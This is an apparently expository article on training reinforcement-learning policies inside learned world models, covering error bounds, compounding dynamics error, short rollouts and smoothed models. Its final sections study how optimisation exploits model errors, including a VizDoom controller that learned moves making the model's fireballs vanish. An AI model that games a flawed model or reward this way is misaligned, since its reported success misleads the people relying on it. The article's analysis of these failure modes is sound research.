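# Sources of error when policies are trained inside learned world models

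## How a policy is trained inside a learned world model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Real-world trials can be slow and risky. With a robot arm, for example, each attempt takes time, someone has to reset the scene afterwards, and a half-trained program can break things. Model-based methods need fewer real trials because they first learn to predict how the environment responds to actions, then train the program on those predictions. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses the purest form of this approach, which it calls training in imagination. One learned model generates the trajectories, another scores them, and the real environment is not used in the update. The program therefore learns from the errors in both models as if they were correct.

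The *world model* consists of the *dynamics model*, which predicts what happens next, and the *reward model*, which predicts the score. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this narrow sense, standard in model-based reinforcement learning, with a looser one that covers general-purpose simulators. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning, where the program queries the model each time it has to act, from learning in imagination and from using the model to test a finished program. Only learning in imagination matters here. A program trained this way can run without the world model afterwards, but it may keep the regularities and biases of the imagined experience.

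### State, action, reward and return

Opening a drawer is one of six tasks on which *World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a real robot arm. In this task, the *state* s is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the joint angles, the position of the gripper and how far the drawer is open. Cameras provide only images, so in practice a few recent images, or a compressed code computed from them, stand in for the state. The *action* a is the motor command. The *policy* π is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. Here it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that assigns a probability to every possible action, and the program draws one action according to those probabilities. The true dynamics f then produce the next state from the current state and the action.

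The *reward* r(s, a) is a number for each step, say 1 when the drawer is open and 0 when it is not. Adding up the rewards over H steps gives the *return*,

J(f, r) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

or its average where chance plays a part. The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Dreamer 3, the agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, uses γ = 0.997. At that value a reward 100 steps away counts for 74% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for 5%. Opening the drawer sooner therefore earns more.

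Training in imagination replaces the real dynamics f with the dynamics model f̂ and the real reward r with the reward model r̂. Training therefore increases the policy's return in the world model, J(f̂, r̂), but the goal is a high return in the real environment, J(f, r). The difference is the *return gap*. A drawer policy with a return of 0.9 in the world model and 0.4 on the real arm has a gap of 0.5.

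### The training loop

Training starts with real transitions, each a record of a state, an action and the state that followed. For each of six simulated tasks, Jiang and colleagues gathered 50 expert demonstrations, 150 attempts by a policy that imitated the demonstrations, and 30 runs of random actions. At 50 steps a run, that makes 11,500 transitions per task. Leaving out the random runs clearly lowered the trained policy's success on the two tasks where they tested this. Demonstrations contain few of the many bad actions that a policy tries during training.

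The next step is to train the dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from a recorded state and action. Training adjusts the network until its prediction is close to the recorded next state. World4RL predicts camera images using a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step) that takes the last four frames and the actions as input. The Dreamer agents compress each image into a compact code and predict the next code, which takes far less computation. *Dreamer 2*, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), could run 2,500 imagined trajectories in parallel on one graphics card.

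The labels for training the reward model come from different sources. Where the environment provides a score, as a video game does, the recorded rewards serve as labels. Robots usually have no such score, so World4RL uses a success classifier, an image network trained on frames marked as success or failure, to assign a reward to each predicted frame. People can also supply labels, as preferences between outcomes or as expert ratings, which Timor and colleagues describe as typically more expensive to collect than transitions. In *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a value model learns how far along a task each image is, with a further signal of +1 at the end of a successful attempt or −1 at the end of a failed one. An imagined trajectory can therefore be scored before it reaches the end of the task.

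With both models in place, the program generates *imagined rollouts*. A rollout begins from a recorded state. The policy picks an action, f̂ predicts the next state, the policy acts on that predicted state, and so on, while r̂ scores each step. From the second step on, f̂ predicts from its own output, so its errors can compound. Designers therefore keep rollouts short. Dreamer 3 stops after 16 steps, and Yang and colleagues extend a rollout from a recorded state at most twice, each time by one short block of actions.

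The program uses the scored rollouts to estimate the *policy gradient*, the direction of change in θ that raises the return fastest, and moves the policy a small step in that direction. Dreamer 3 keeps collecting real transitions while it trains all its parts, so new data come from wherever the current policy goes. World4RL freezes its world model and doesn't return to the robot until the final test. *Offline* training like this gives no chance to discover that a prediction was wrong. RISE mixes recorded data into each training batch to anchor the policy. When recorded data made up a tenth of the mix, the success rate on a brick-sorting task was 5%; it was 50% at six tenths and 30% at nine tenths.

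### Three ways to get the gradient

The classical estimator is REINFORCE, due to Ronald Williams (1992). From K rollouts it computes

ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ

where the outer sum runs over the rollouts, the inner sum over the steps of each, and Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … is the return from step t to the end of the rollout. The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which θ must move to make the chosen action more probable. Suppose the gripper hooks the handle in one rollout and the drawer opens, and in another it slides off and nothing happens. The first rollout pushes up the probability of hooking the handle in proportion to the return that followed. The second has a return of zero and pushes nothing.

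The formula contains no derivative of the dynamics. The probability of a whole rollout is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities of the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. REINFORCE therefore works with any simulator that can produce samples. (Both Timor and colleagues and the Dreamer 3 paper print the estimator without the factor γᵗ. Strictly, the gradient of the discounted return needs it, but over 16 steps at γ = 0.997 it never falls below 0.95.)

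*Dream to Fly* (2025), which applies Dreamer 3 to drone flight, calls REINFORCE unbiased but high-variance. Inside a learned model, "unbiased" means that ĝ, averaged over many imagined rollouts, points in the right direction for J(f̂, r̂). The estimator does not guarantee that this is also the right direction for J(f, r).

A learned *critic* is a further network that estimates the return to expect from a state. Subtracting its estimate from the Gₜ that multiplies the log-probability term leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces its variance, because an action now gets credit only for doing better than expected. The critic also estimates the return from the steps after the rollout ends. If the drawer takes 50 steps to open, a 16-step rollout from the start contains no reward, and the critic's estimate at the last step is the only signal. But the critic learns largely from imagined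 returns, so errors in f̂ and r̂ affect it too. In Dreamer 3 it also trains on recorded trajectories, at a lower weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the resulting loss for the Dreamer agents, which treats the return minus the critic's estimate as a constant and differentiates only log π.

Since f̂ and r̂ are usually neural networks, backpropagation through the model can apply the chain rule from θ to the reward. A change in θ shifts the action, f̂ gives the resulting shift in the next state, and r̂ gives the shift in reward. *DiffDreamer* (2026), on quadrotor control, writes the policy's objective in a simplified form that emphasizes this flow of gradients along the imagined trajectory, whereas Dreamer 3 as published uses REINFORCE for both discrete and continuous actions. The chain rule extracts more information from each rollout, but it relies on the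 slopes of f̂ and r̂, and a network can predict next states accurately even when its slopes are quite wrong.

Recent systems mostly use methods related to REINFORCE, combined with a critic. World4RL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the offline successor to earlier Dreamer agents. Dreamer 4 updates its policy using only whether the return is above or below the critic's estimate, not by how much. It also penalizes the policy for drifting from one that imitates the recorded behaviour.

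### From Dyna to robot policies

The idea of training a policy on a model's predictions goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which alternated between learning from real transitions and learning from imagined ones. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small controller entirely inside a neural network's "dream" of a video game and then transferred it to the actual game, though they optimised it with an evolution strategy rather than a policy gradient.

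Later versions of Dreamer extended the method to more kinds of task. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the preprint on Dreamer 3, the first version handled only continuous control and the second surpassed human performance on Atari games. Hafner and colleagues report that the third outperformed specialised methods on over 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. It also collected diamonds in Minecraft without human data, which they believe no algorithm had done before.

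Dreamer 4 also learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, but without access to the game during training, which is much closer to training purely in imagination. Hafner and colleagues first train the dynamics model on video, then add the reward model and a policy trained by imitation, and finally improve the policy on imagined rollouts alone. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They report that Dreamer 4 is the first agent to do so from offline data alone, and that it used one hundredth as much data as an earlier offline agent from OpenAI.

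Robotics work followed in 2025 and 2026, with video generators as dynamics models. Jiang and colleagues report that, on the real arm, refinement in imagination raised average success over six tasks from 68.3% to 93.3%. However, the starting policy was weak, and a stronger imitation method with no world model reached 88.3% in the same comparison. With 20 trials per task from a fixed starting position, the remaining five points amount to six trials out of 120. RISE has a more convincing margin. Training raised its policy's success rate from 35% to 85% at sorting bricks on a moving belt, from 30% to 85% at packing a backpack, and from 35% to 95% at closing a box. The best competing method reached 50%, 50% and 60%. In an ablation on the brick task, success was 40% when the policy trained only on new actions from recorded states and 70% when it could also continue from states that the dynamics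 model had generated, which suggests that the imagined states account for a large part of the gain.

So the method works on some hard tasks. But Yang and colleagues concede that their model still produces physically implausible transitions in rare situations, and a policy's failure on the robot does not reveal which part of the world model was at fault.

### Four sources of error

*Dynamics-model error* is the difference between the predicted f̂(s, a) and the true f(s, a). It arises when the program fits the dynamics model, and it makes the rollout inaccurate. For instance, f̂ may predict that the drawer follows the gripper when the gripper has actually slipped. A policy can learn to rely on such a mistake, which is called model exploitation.

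*Reward-model error* is the difference between r̂(s, a) and r(s, a). Fitting the reward model introduces this error, which takes effect when the model assigns rewards. For example, a success classifier that assigns full reward to a half-open drawer has this error, even if every predicted image is perfect.

*Label noise* is random error with mean zero that enters earlier, when someone or something produces the labels. A person rating how far the drawer has opened will be a little too generous one time and a little too strict the next. In setups that label the rollouts directly, without a reward model, this noise enters Gₜ directly.

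*Reward bias* is error that depends on the state and action and stays the same when the reward is estimated again. If the camera angle makes a half-open drawer look open, a rater will overrate it every time, and so will other raters who see the same image. Bias can come from the labels, as in this example, or from the reward model itself.

These four sources of error overlap. Label noise and reward bias both cause reward-model error, so adding them to it would count the same mistake twice. Too few labels can also cause it, as can rollouts that reach states unlike any that were labeled. Label noise becomes a bias for the policy once the reward model is fixed, because the errors the model learned from noisy labels then recur identically at every query. Timor and colleagues therefore split the return gap into only two parts, one for each model, and study noise and bias separately through their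 effect on ĝ.

### Three sample counts

"More data" can mean three things in this loop, and people often confuse them. N_dyn is the number of real transitions used to train the dynamics model. N_rew is the number of reward labels used to train the reward model. K is the number of rollouts used in each gradient estimate.

When the environment gives a reward at every step, each recorded step supplies one transition and one label, so N_dyn equals N_rew. The two numbers differ when labeling takes separate work. World4RL, for example, uses the random runs to train the dynamics model but not the success classifier, which learns from the demonstrations and the policy's own attempts. K, the number of imagined rollouts, can be very large because these rollouts use computing time but no robot time. Adding more makes ĝ a steadier estimate of the gradient inside the world model, but it doesn't change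 f̂ or r̂, because imagined rollouts contain no new observations of the drawer.

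## Dynamics-model error and how it grows along a rollout

Suppose f̂ places the drawer a millimetre too far out early in an imagined rollout. This error can fade, add to later errors or multiply, depending on how strongly the dynamics and the policy react to small differences in the state.

### The error recursion

A real trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … and an imagined one ŝ₀, ŝ₁, ŝ₂, … start from the same recorded state and follow the same policy. Timor and colleagues assume that the policy, the environment and the learned model f̂ are deterministic, so the state determines the action, and the two together determine the next state. Let dₜ be the distance between sₜ and ŝₜ, so that d₀ = 0, and let ε_dyn be the largest one-step error that f̂ makes anywhere.

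At each later step the distance has two causes. The trajectories were already apart, so even the true dynamics would take them to different places, and on the imagined side f̂ stands in for f. Adding and subtracting f(ŝₜ, âₜ), the true outcome at the imagined state, separates these causes:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − f(ŝₜ, âₜ)‖ + ‖f(ŝₜ, âₜ) − f̂(ŝₜ, âₜ)‖

The last term is at most ε_dyn. The other one depends on *Lipschitz constants*, where the Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the policy has constant L_π, the two actions differ by at most L_π dₜ. If the true dynamics have constant L_f, the next states then differ by at most L_f (dₜ + L_π dₜ). So

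dₜ₊₁ ≤ L dₜ + ε_dyn, with L = L_f (1 + L_π)

and, starting from zero,

dₜ ≤ ε_dyn (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds a new one-step error. The table gives the resulting limit on dₜ as a multiple of ε_dyn.

| L | After 5 steps | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 72 | about 45,500 |

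How error grows along a rollout depends on the factor by which each step multiplies the error already present. If the factor is below 1, old errors shrink and the total levels off. If it is exactly 1, errors add up. If it is above 1, they grow exponentially, and a one-step error too small to notice in testing can ruin a 50-step rollout.

These are upper limits, and L is calculated as if every reaction of the policy increased the error, although feedback often reduces it. An example is the one-dimensional system f(s, a) = s + a with the policy π(s) = −s/2, which always moves halfway back to zero. Here L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so L = 1.5 and the limit after 15 steps is about 874 times the one-step error. But the policy and the dynamics together halve the distance between any two states at every step, so the actual error never exceeds twice the one-step error.

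### From wrong states to a wrong return

An inaccurate state matters to the policy only through the reward. Timor and colleagues split the reward error at each step in the same way as the state error:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − r̂(ŝₜ, âₜ) = [r(sₜ, aₜ) − r(ŝₜ, âₜ)] + [r(ŝₜ, âₜ) − r̂(ŝₜ, âₜ)]

The first bracket is the effect of scoring the wrong state with the right reward. It is at most L_r (1 + L_π) dₜ, where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of r. The second bracket is the reward model's own error, at most ε_rew. Inserting the limit on dₜ, discounting and summing over all steps gives their Lemma 1:

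|J(f, r) − J(f̂, r̂)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γ L_r (1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

The coefficient of ε_rew is simply 1 + γ + γ² + …, the same error repeated at every step with ever less weight. It contains no L, because a wrong score does not change where the trajectory goes next. (It can change where training takes the policy, but the lemma compares the returns of one fixed policy.)

The coefficient of ε_dyn has three parts. L_r (1 + L_π) converts a distance between states into a difference in reward. The factor 1/(1 − γL) adds up the later effects of a one-step error, which grows by up to a factor of L per step while discounting multiplies its weight by γ. The factor γ/(1 − γ) accounts for a new error entering at every step.

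With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.8, L_π = 0.25 and L_r = 1, L is 1, and the coefficients are 10 for the reward error and 112.5 for the dynamics error. A reward error of 0.01 can therefore lower the return by 0.1, and a state error of 0.01 can lower it by 1.125. The dynamics coefficient is about 11 times larger, but the two errors have different units, so this ratio alone does not make the dynamics model the bigger problem.

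The dynamics coefficient is very sensitive to L. Raising L_f by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.88, raises the coefficient tenfold to 1,125, because γL moves from 0.9 to 0.99. At γL = 1 the sum no longer converges and the lemma does not apply. Timor and colleagues leave that case open. The condition γL < 1 is strict for the discount factors used in practice. At Dreamer 3's γ = 0.997, L must stay below about 1.003. Even the system s + a above, where states persist unless the policy moves them, fails this condition for almost any policy that reacts to the state. The argument then gives no figure for the return gap, though the real gap is still finite if rewards have a limited range, as they usually do.

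### Whose Lipschitz constants?

Timor and colleagues describe L_f and L_r as properties of the *learned* dynamics and reward, and they draw a design rule from the lemma: choose representations in which these constants are low. Their proof, however, uses the constants of the true f and r. The learned maps enter it only through ε_dyn and ε_rew. For a robot arm this is a real difference, because a designer can smooth f̂ by changing the network or its training, while the physics of the drawer stay as they are. (A learned encoder does change the distances between states, and with them even the constants of the true dynamics.)

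A small change to the proof gives the version that the design rule needs. Instead of adding and subtracting the true outcome at the imagined state, use the predicted outcome at the real state, f̂(sₜ, aₜ):

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − f̂(sₜ, aₜ)‖ + ‖f̂(sₜ, aₜ) − f̂(ŝₜ, âₜ)‖

The first term is now at most ε_dyn, and the Lipschitz constant of the learned model f̂ limits how much each step amplifies the existing error. Making the same switch in the reward replaces L_r with the Lipschitz constant of r̂. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the condition becomes γL < 1, where L is now computed from the Lipschitz constant of f̂.

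*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the result that Timor and colleagues extend. It derives the error bound with the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics and with that of the learned model, then keeps the smaller of the two. The analysis allows random transitions but assumes that the reward is known. Its multi-step bound fixes the sequence of actions in advance, so the policy's Lipschitz constant, L_π, does not appear. The paper shows that the bound is tight for linear deterministic dynamics.

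The choice of split also determines which states' one-step errors matter. Timor and colleagues' proof uses the error at imagined states, which no one can check against a recording, while the other split uses the error at states the policy actually visits. This difference doesn't matter if ε_dyn is a maximum over all states, but any measured error comes from particular states.

The version of the bound with learned constants helps most where the true dynamics jump, as when a gripper either catches the handle or slips past it. L_f is then infinite, while a smooth f̂ still has a finite constant. But a continuous f̂ cannot reproduce the jump, so its largest one-step error is at least half the jump's height. Timor and colleagues note more generally that lower constants tighten the bound only if ε_dyn does not rise by more than the coefficient falls.

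### How loose the bound is

Timor and colleagues built 525 test configurations to measure how close actual return gaps come to the lemma's bound. Each had known dynamics and reward maps, a policy, and a perturbed copy of both maps that served as the world model. They computed the Lipschitz constants analytically and divided the actual return gap by the bound. In 150 synthetic configurations, the maps satisfied the lemma's assumptions everywhere. The other 375 came from a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, which is Lipschitz only within a limited region.

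The gap never exceeded the bound, which is mainly a check on the formula and the code, since a correct theorem can't fail where its assumptions hold. The median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 29 on the linear-quadratic problem and 286 on the synthetic one. In both groups, the gap in the tightest case was within 0.1% of the bound, so reducing the constant in front of the formula by more than 0.1% would make the bound fail. The gap was less than 1% of the bound in about two thirds of the synthetic configurations and more than half of it in the rest.

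So the lemma is a poor predictor of the return gap for a given world model, but a better guide to what makes the gap larger. The test used no trained networks or random dynamics, and none of its policies were trained in imagination. A policy that training has pushed towards the errors of f̂ may well be closer to the worst case than the policies tested.

### The simulation lemma

An older bound makes no use of distance at all. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in work on exploration published in 2002. It compares probabilities: ε_T is the sum, over all possible next states, of the differences between the true and the predicted probability. A model that sends 1% of the probability to the wrong states has ε_T = 0.02. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a reward error of at most ε_R, the gap in return is at most

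ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The lemma does not depend on a Lipschitz constant, so it applies to dynamics that jump or amplify small differences. But a predicted state that is off by even one millimetre counts as completely wrong.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula overcounts. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, and over a long horizon these shares add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and the imagined distribution of states. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains. Their bound is

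1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

If γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0 and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the original lemma bounds the gap at 99. The highest possible return is 100, so this bound rules out almost nothing. The tight version bounds the gap at about 50.

A two-state example reaches that limit exactly. In the real environment, state 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step, state 2 gives none, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. In the model, the only difference is that the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability ε_T/2 at each step. This has the same effect as a lower discount factor, because it makes future reward steadily less likely. For small errors, the original lemma is the best linear approximation to the tight one.

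Both bounds compare one policy's value in two environments. Lobel and Parr also compare two policies in the real environment, the best policy overall and the policy that is best inside the model. The second policy's value falls short of the first's by at most twice the bound, because the model can underestimate the value of the first and overestimate the value of the second.

### Is accumulation really the problem?

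Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the factor 1/(1 − γ)² as quadratic growth with the horizon and call it a major issue of model learning. Nan Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the growth linear in essentially the same inequality. The two descriptions differ largely in whether the bound is measured relative to the highest possible return, which grows like 1/(1 − γ). Dividing by that maximum leaves only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). Jiang adds that linear growth is the best one can hope for in general, and that popular methods without a dynamics model often do worse.

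He suggests that learned models have a bad reputation for compounding error because practitioners minimise the wrong one-step error. The simulation lemma requires the predicted *probabilities* of next states to be close to the true ones. A model that outputs probabilities and learns by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible, can achieve this, given enough data and a model class that contains the true dynamics. But many deep-learning systems predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. A prediction that is slightly off then has a tiny loss, even though its error in terms of probability is as large as it can be.

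If a drawer sticks half the time and slides open the other half, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is a half-open drawer, which never occurs. f̂ then has to predict the next step from a state that no recording contains. As evidence that this happens, Nan Jiang cites 2017 work by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels generated configurations that the real system can never produce, often followed by severe error growth.

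Squared error is a sensible loss only if nearby states have similar returns. If the expected return from a state changes by at most L_V times the distance moved, a small error in the predicted state causes a small error in return. This condition connects his argument to Lemma 1, whose assumptions imply that L_V is at most L_r (1 + L_π)/(1 − γL). Multiplying that bound by γ/(1 − γ) gives the lemma's coefficient for ε_dyn. In the numerical example, L_V is 12.5 and γ/(1 − γ) is 9, so the coefficient is 112.5.

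So the two accounts are similar in substance. When L is small, squared error is a fair measure and errors stay modest. When L is large, the problem can be described either as small errors that grow or as a loss that is small even for errors with large consequences. Nan Jiang's version is more useful in practice because it directs attention to what the model learns to predict. However, he presents it as a possible explanation, and the note contains no experiment comparing the two losses.

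In his note, Nan Jiang also warns against replacing the loss with one that looks only at rewards. MuZero, a game-playing agent from 2020, popularised training a model so that its rollouts predict the recorded rewards, without checking the states. Jiang constructs a two-step environment in which this fails. The agent reaches state A or state C with equal probability. The left action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and the right action does the reverse. A false model that always leads to a state B, where both actions give a reward of 1/2, has an expected loss of 1/4, against 1/2 for the true model. Yet a policy that goes left in A and right in C gets a reward of 1 in the real environment and only 1/2 in the false model. More data does not help, because the false model has the lower loss even with an infinite amount.

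### Short rollouts from real states

The most common response is to keep f̂ unchanged and shorten the rollouts, so that errors have less time to grow. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts many short rollouts from recorded states, resetting dₜ to zero each time. With L = 1.2, dₜ can reach 72 times the one-step error by the end of a 15-step rollout, but at most 7.4 times by the end of each of three five-step rollouts.

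The effect on the return is similar. If the sum in Lemma 1 stops after H steps, it is finite for any L. With γ = 0.9, L = 1.2, L_π = 0.25 and L_r = 1, the infinite sum diverges, but the dynamics coefficient is about 139 for H = 16 and about 11 for H = 5.

Janner and colleagues report that MBPO learned from less real data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. It also worked on horizons at which other model-based methods failed entirely. Their theory did not predict these results, and they call it overly pessimistic because, taken literally, it implies that recorded data is always preferable to imagined data. They justify the rollouts by adding a measured estimate of how well the model generalises to new policies. MBPO also trains the policy on real data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes current practice as training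 on a mixture in which imagined transitions may outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times, with the real ones kept to limit model bias.

Recorded states are also good starting points because f̂ was trained on them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that rollouts therefore begin where the model is accurate and move away from that region as they get longer. Its method estimates where f̂ is reliable and varies the rollout length accordingly.

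Shorter rollouts make training depend more on the critic. With γ = 0.997 and a constant reward, the first 16 steps contribute less than 5% of the total return, and the critic estimates the rest. A state that the new policy would reach only after 50 steps may also be missing from both the recordings and the rollouts. Shortening the rollout therefore prevents error from growing in the states but moves some of the error into the critic.

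### Predicting several steps at once

If errors grow because f̂ takes its own output as input, another remedy is to stop feeding that output back. A *multi-step model* takes the current state and a list of planned actions and predicts all the following states together. Luo and colleagues state that the model never receives its own faulty predictions as input within that block of predictions, but that the map over several steps is more complicated than the map over one, so each prediction may be worse.

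In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) pair such a model with a policy that also outputs a block of actions. One call to each network produces a whole imagined rollout, in a compressed code rather than in images. On the real system, the policy executes only the first action of the block and then gets a new observation, so it can still respond to unexpected events. Song, Wang and Li tested the method on 19 tasks using a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions. It had the best average performance of the methods compared, which included Dreamer 3 and TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that plans before every action.

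In their measurements, the one-step model's error grew much faster along the rollout than the block models' error, which stayed lower throughout. Predicting each block directly removes the recursion, but the block models' error still rose with the length of the block. The policy did best with blocks of two and four steps and got worse at five.

In an ablation, Song and colleagues kept the block policy but replaced the block model with a one-step model called repeatedly. The walking score fell from 954 to 22 and the running score from 629 to 10. They attribute the drops to unstable gradients, but the ablation can't separate the effect of unstable gradients from that of prediction error, because the one-step model reintroduces both.

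### Smoother models and the gradient

The learned-constant form of Lemma 1 suggests another remedy, which is to make f̂ less steep by limiting how much each layer of the network can stretch its input. Asadi and colleagues report benefits from controlling the Lipschitz constant of neural-network models. Timor and colleagues connect the idea to *temporal straightening*, a training objective that encourages the steps of a rollout in the compressed code to point in the same direction. They prove that if the step from one code to the next varies slowly from place to place, the rollout is nearly straight. They do not prove the converse, so training for straightness need not produce a smooth model. Even a slowly varying step only brings the model's Lipschitz constant close to 1, where errors add up instead of multiplying but do not die out.

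Smoothness matters even more when training backpropagates through the model. The derivative of an imagined state with respect to the policy's parameters follows its own recursion:

dŝₜ₊₁/dθ = (∂f̂/∂s + ∂f̂/∂a · ∂π/∂s) · dŝₜ/dθ + ∂f̂/∂a · ∂π/∂θ

(Song and colleagues omit the last term, which would keep the gradient at zero because θ does not affect the starting state.) The factor in brackets has size at most L, which includes the Lipschitz constant of f̂. A 15-step rollout multiplies 15 such factors, so the product can reach 15 at L = 1.2 and shrinks to less than 0.04 at L = 0.8. Steep models therefore produce gradients that vary widely, while the gradients of very flat models lose the influence of early actions.

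A learned model can predict accurately and still have inaccurate gradients. For example, if the true dynamics are f(s) and the model is f̂(s) = f(s) + 0.01 sin(100s), the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 1, which is enough to reverse the direction of an update. Contacts cause a different problem because they can make the dynamics jump. The slopes on either side of a jump may look harmless, and an average of sampled slopes misses the jump itself. A smooth approximation spreads the jump over a range of states, so the gradient can reflect it.

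Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *PWM* that, for policies that learn from such gradients, a smoother world model can be better even if it is less accurate. Their simplest example is a ball thrown towards a wall, which it sticks to if it hits. The task is to find the throwing angle that carries the ball furthest. They trained two small networks to predict the distance from the angle, then followed each network's gradient from the same starting angle. One network used ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner. The other used SimNorm, which turns groups of values into proportions that sum to one and so keeps the output smoother.

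| Function followed | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best throw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The less accurate network led to a far better throw than the more accurate one, and perfect knowledge of the true function led to the worst throw. But this result comes from one problem with one adjustable number and one starting angle. The networks also predict the outcome directly, so error can't build up along a rollout.

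Results on larger tasks are similar, with some caveats. On a simulated four-legged walker, Georgiev and colleagues compared three world models with increasingly strong smoothing. Smoother models had higher training loss but produced policies with higher final reward, although the least smoothed model gave faster progress early on. The training losses are hard to compare, however, because each is measured largely in the model's own compressed representation, which changes with the activation function. In five locomotion tasks, their method also reached higher rewards overall than one that differentiates through the true simulator, though it scaled poorly to the task with the most action dimensions. The world models in those tasks kept learning from real interaction, so this was not a test of training purely in imagination. On an 80-task benchmark, where the policies trained from recorded data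 alone, rewards were up to 27% higher than TD-MPC2's.

Another of their experiments limits the claim. They kept the architecture fixed and trained world models for 50,000, 100,000 or 250,000 steps before training policies in them. Only policies trained in the better-trained models earned high rewards, so accuracy still matters when the degree of smoothing is fixed.

None of this contradicts Lemma 1. A policy's real return depends on how far training can raise J(f̂, r̂) and on how much of that return is lost when the policy is used in reality. The lemma bounds only this loss, while the ball example mostly shows training getting stuck before J(f̂, r̂) is high. REINFORCE does not use the derivatives of f̂, so it gains less from a smooth model, and there is less reason to accept a larger prediction error to get one.

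## How policy optimisation exploits a wrong dynamics model

The bounds on the return gap hold for one fixed policy, but training keeps changing the policy to raise its return in the world model. If an error in f̂ makes an action look better than it is, training moves the policy towards that action. A policy can therefore fail in reality even if f̂ predicted nearly every test transition correctly.

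### Why test error says little about the trained policy

Suppose for now that the reward model is perfect. The return gap e(π) of a policy π then comes only from errors in f̂. Training raises the sum of the real return and this gap, and an imagined rollout doesn't show how much of the sum comes from each.

Suppose 100 candidate policies for opening the drawer all have a real return of 0.5, and e(π) varies independently between them with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is right on average, but the highest imagined return among the candidates will typically be about 0.75, which overstates the real return by 0.25. With 10,000 candidates, the highest is about 0.89. Gradient-based training passes through a great many policies, but neighbouring ones have similar errors, so they aren't independent draws.

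A test set also weights each error in f̂ by how often the transition occurs in the recordings, while the error's effect on the return depends on how often the *new* policy produces that transition. If f̂ is wrong about one recorded transition in a thousand, its test accuracy is 99.9%, but the error affects every rollout of a policy that always produces this transition. The test set does not measure f̂'s accuracy on transitions that are missing from the recordings.

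Errors that make an action look worse than it is do less visible harm. If f̂ wrongly predicts that a good grasp will slip, training steers the policy away from that grasp. The robot misses a useful grasp, but the policy doesn't come to depend on a false prediction.

### The missing fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration using a VizDoom game in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a dynamics model on 10,000 rollouts of random play, then trained a controller inside that model. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. The controller also had access to the model's internal memory, which gave it more ways to steer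 the predictions.

To remedy this, they made the model more random by raising its temperature, which controls how widely its sampled next states vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 rollouts of the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
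| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

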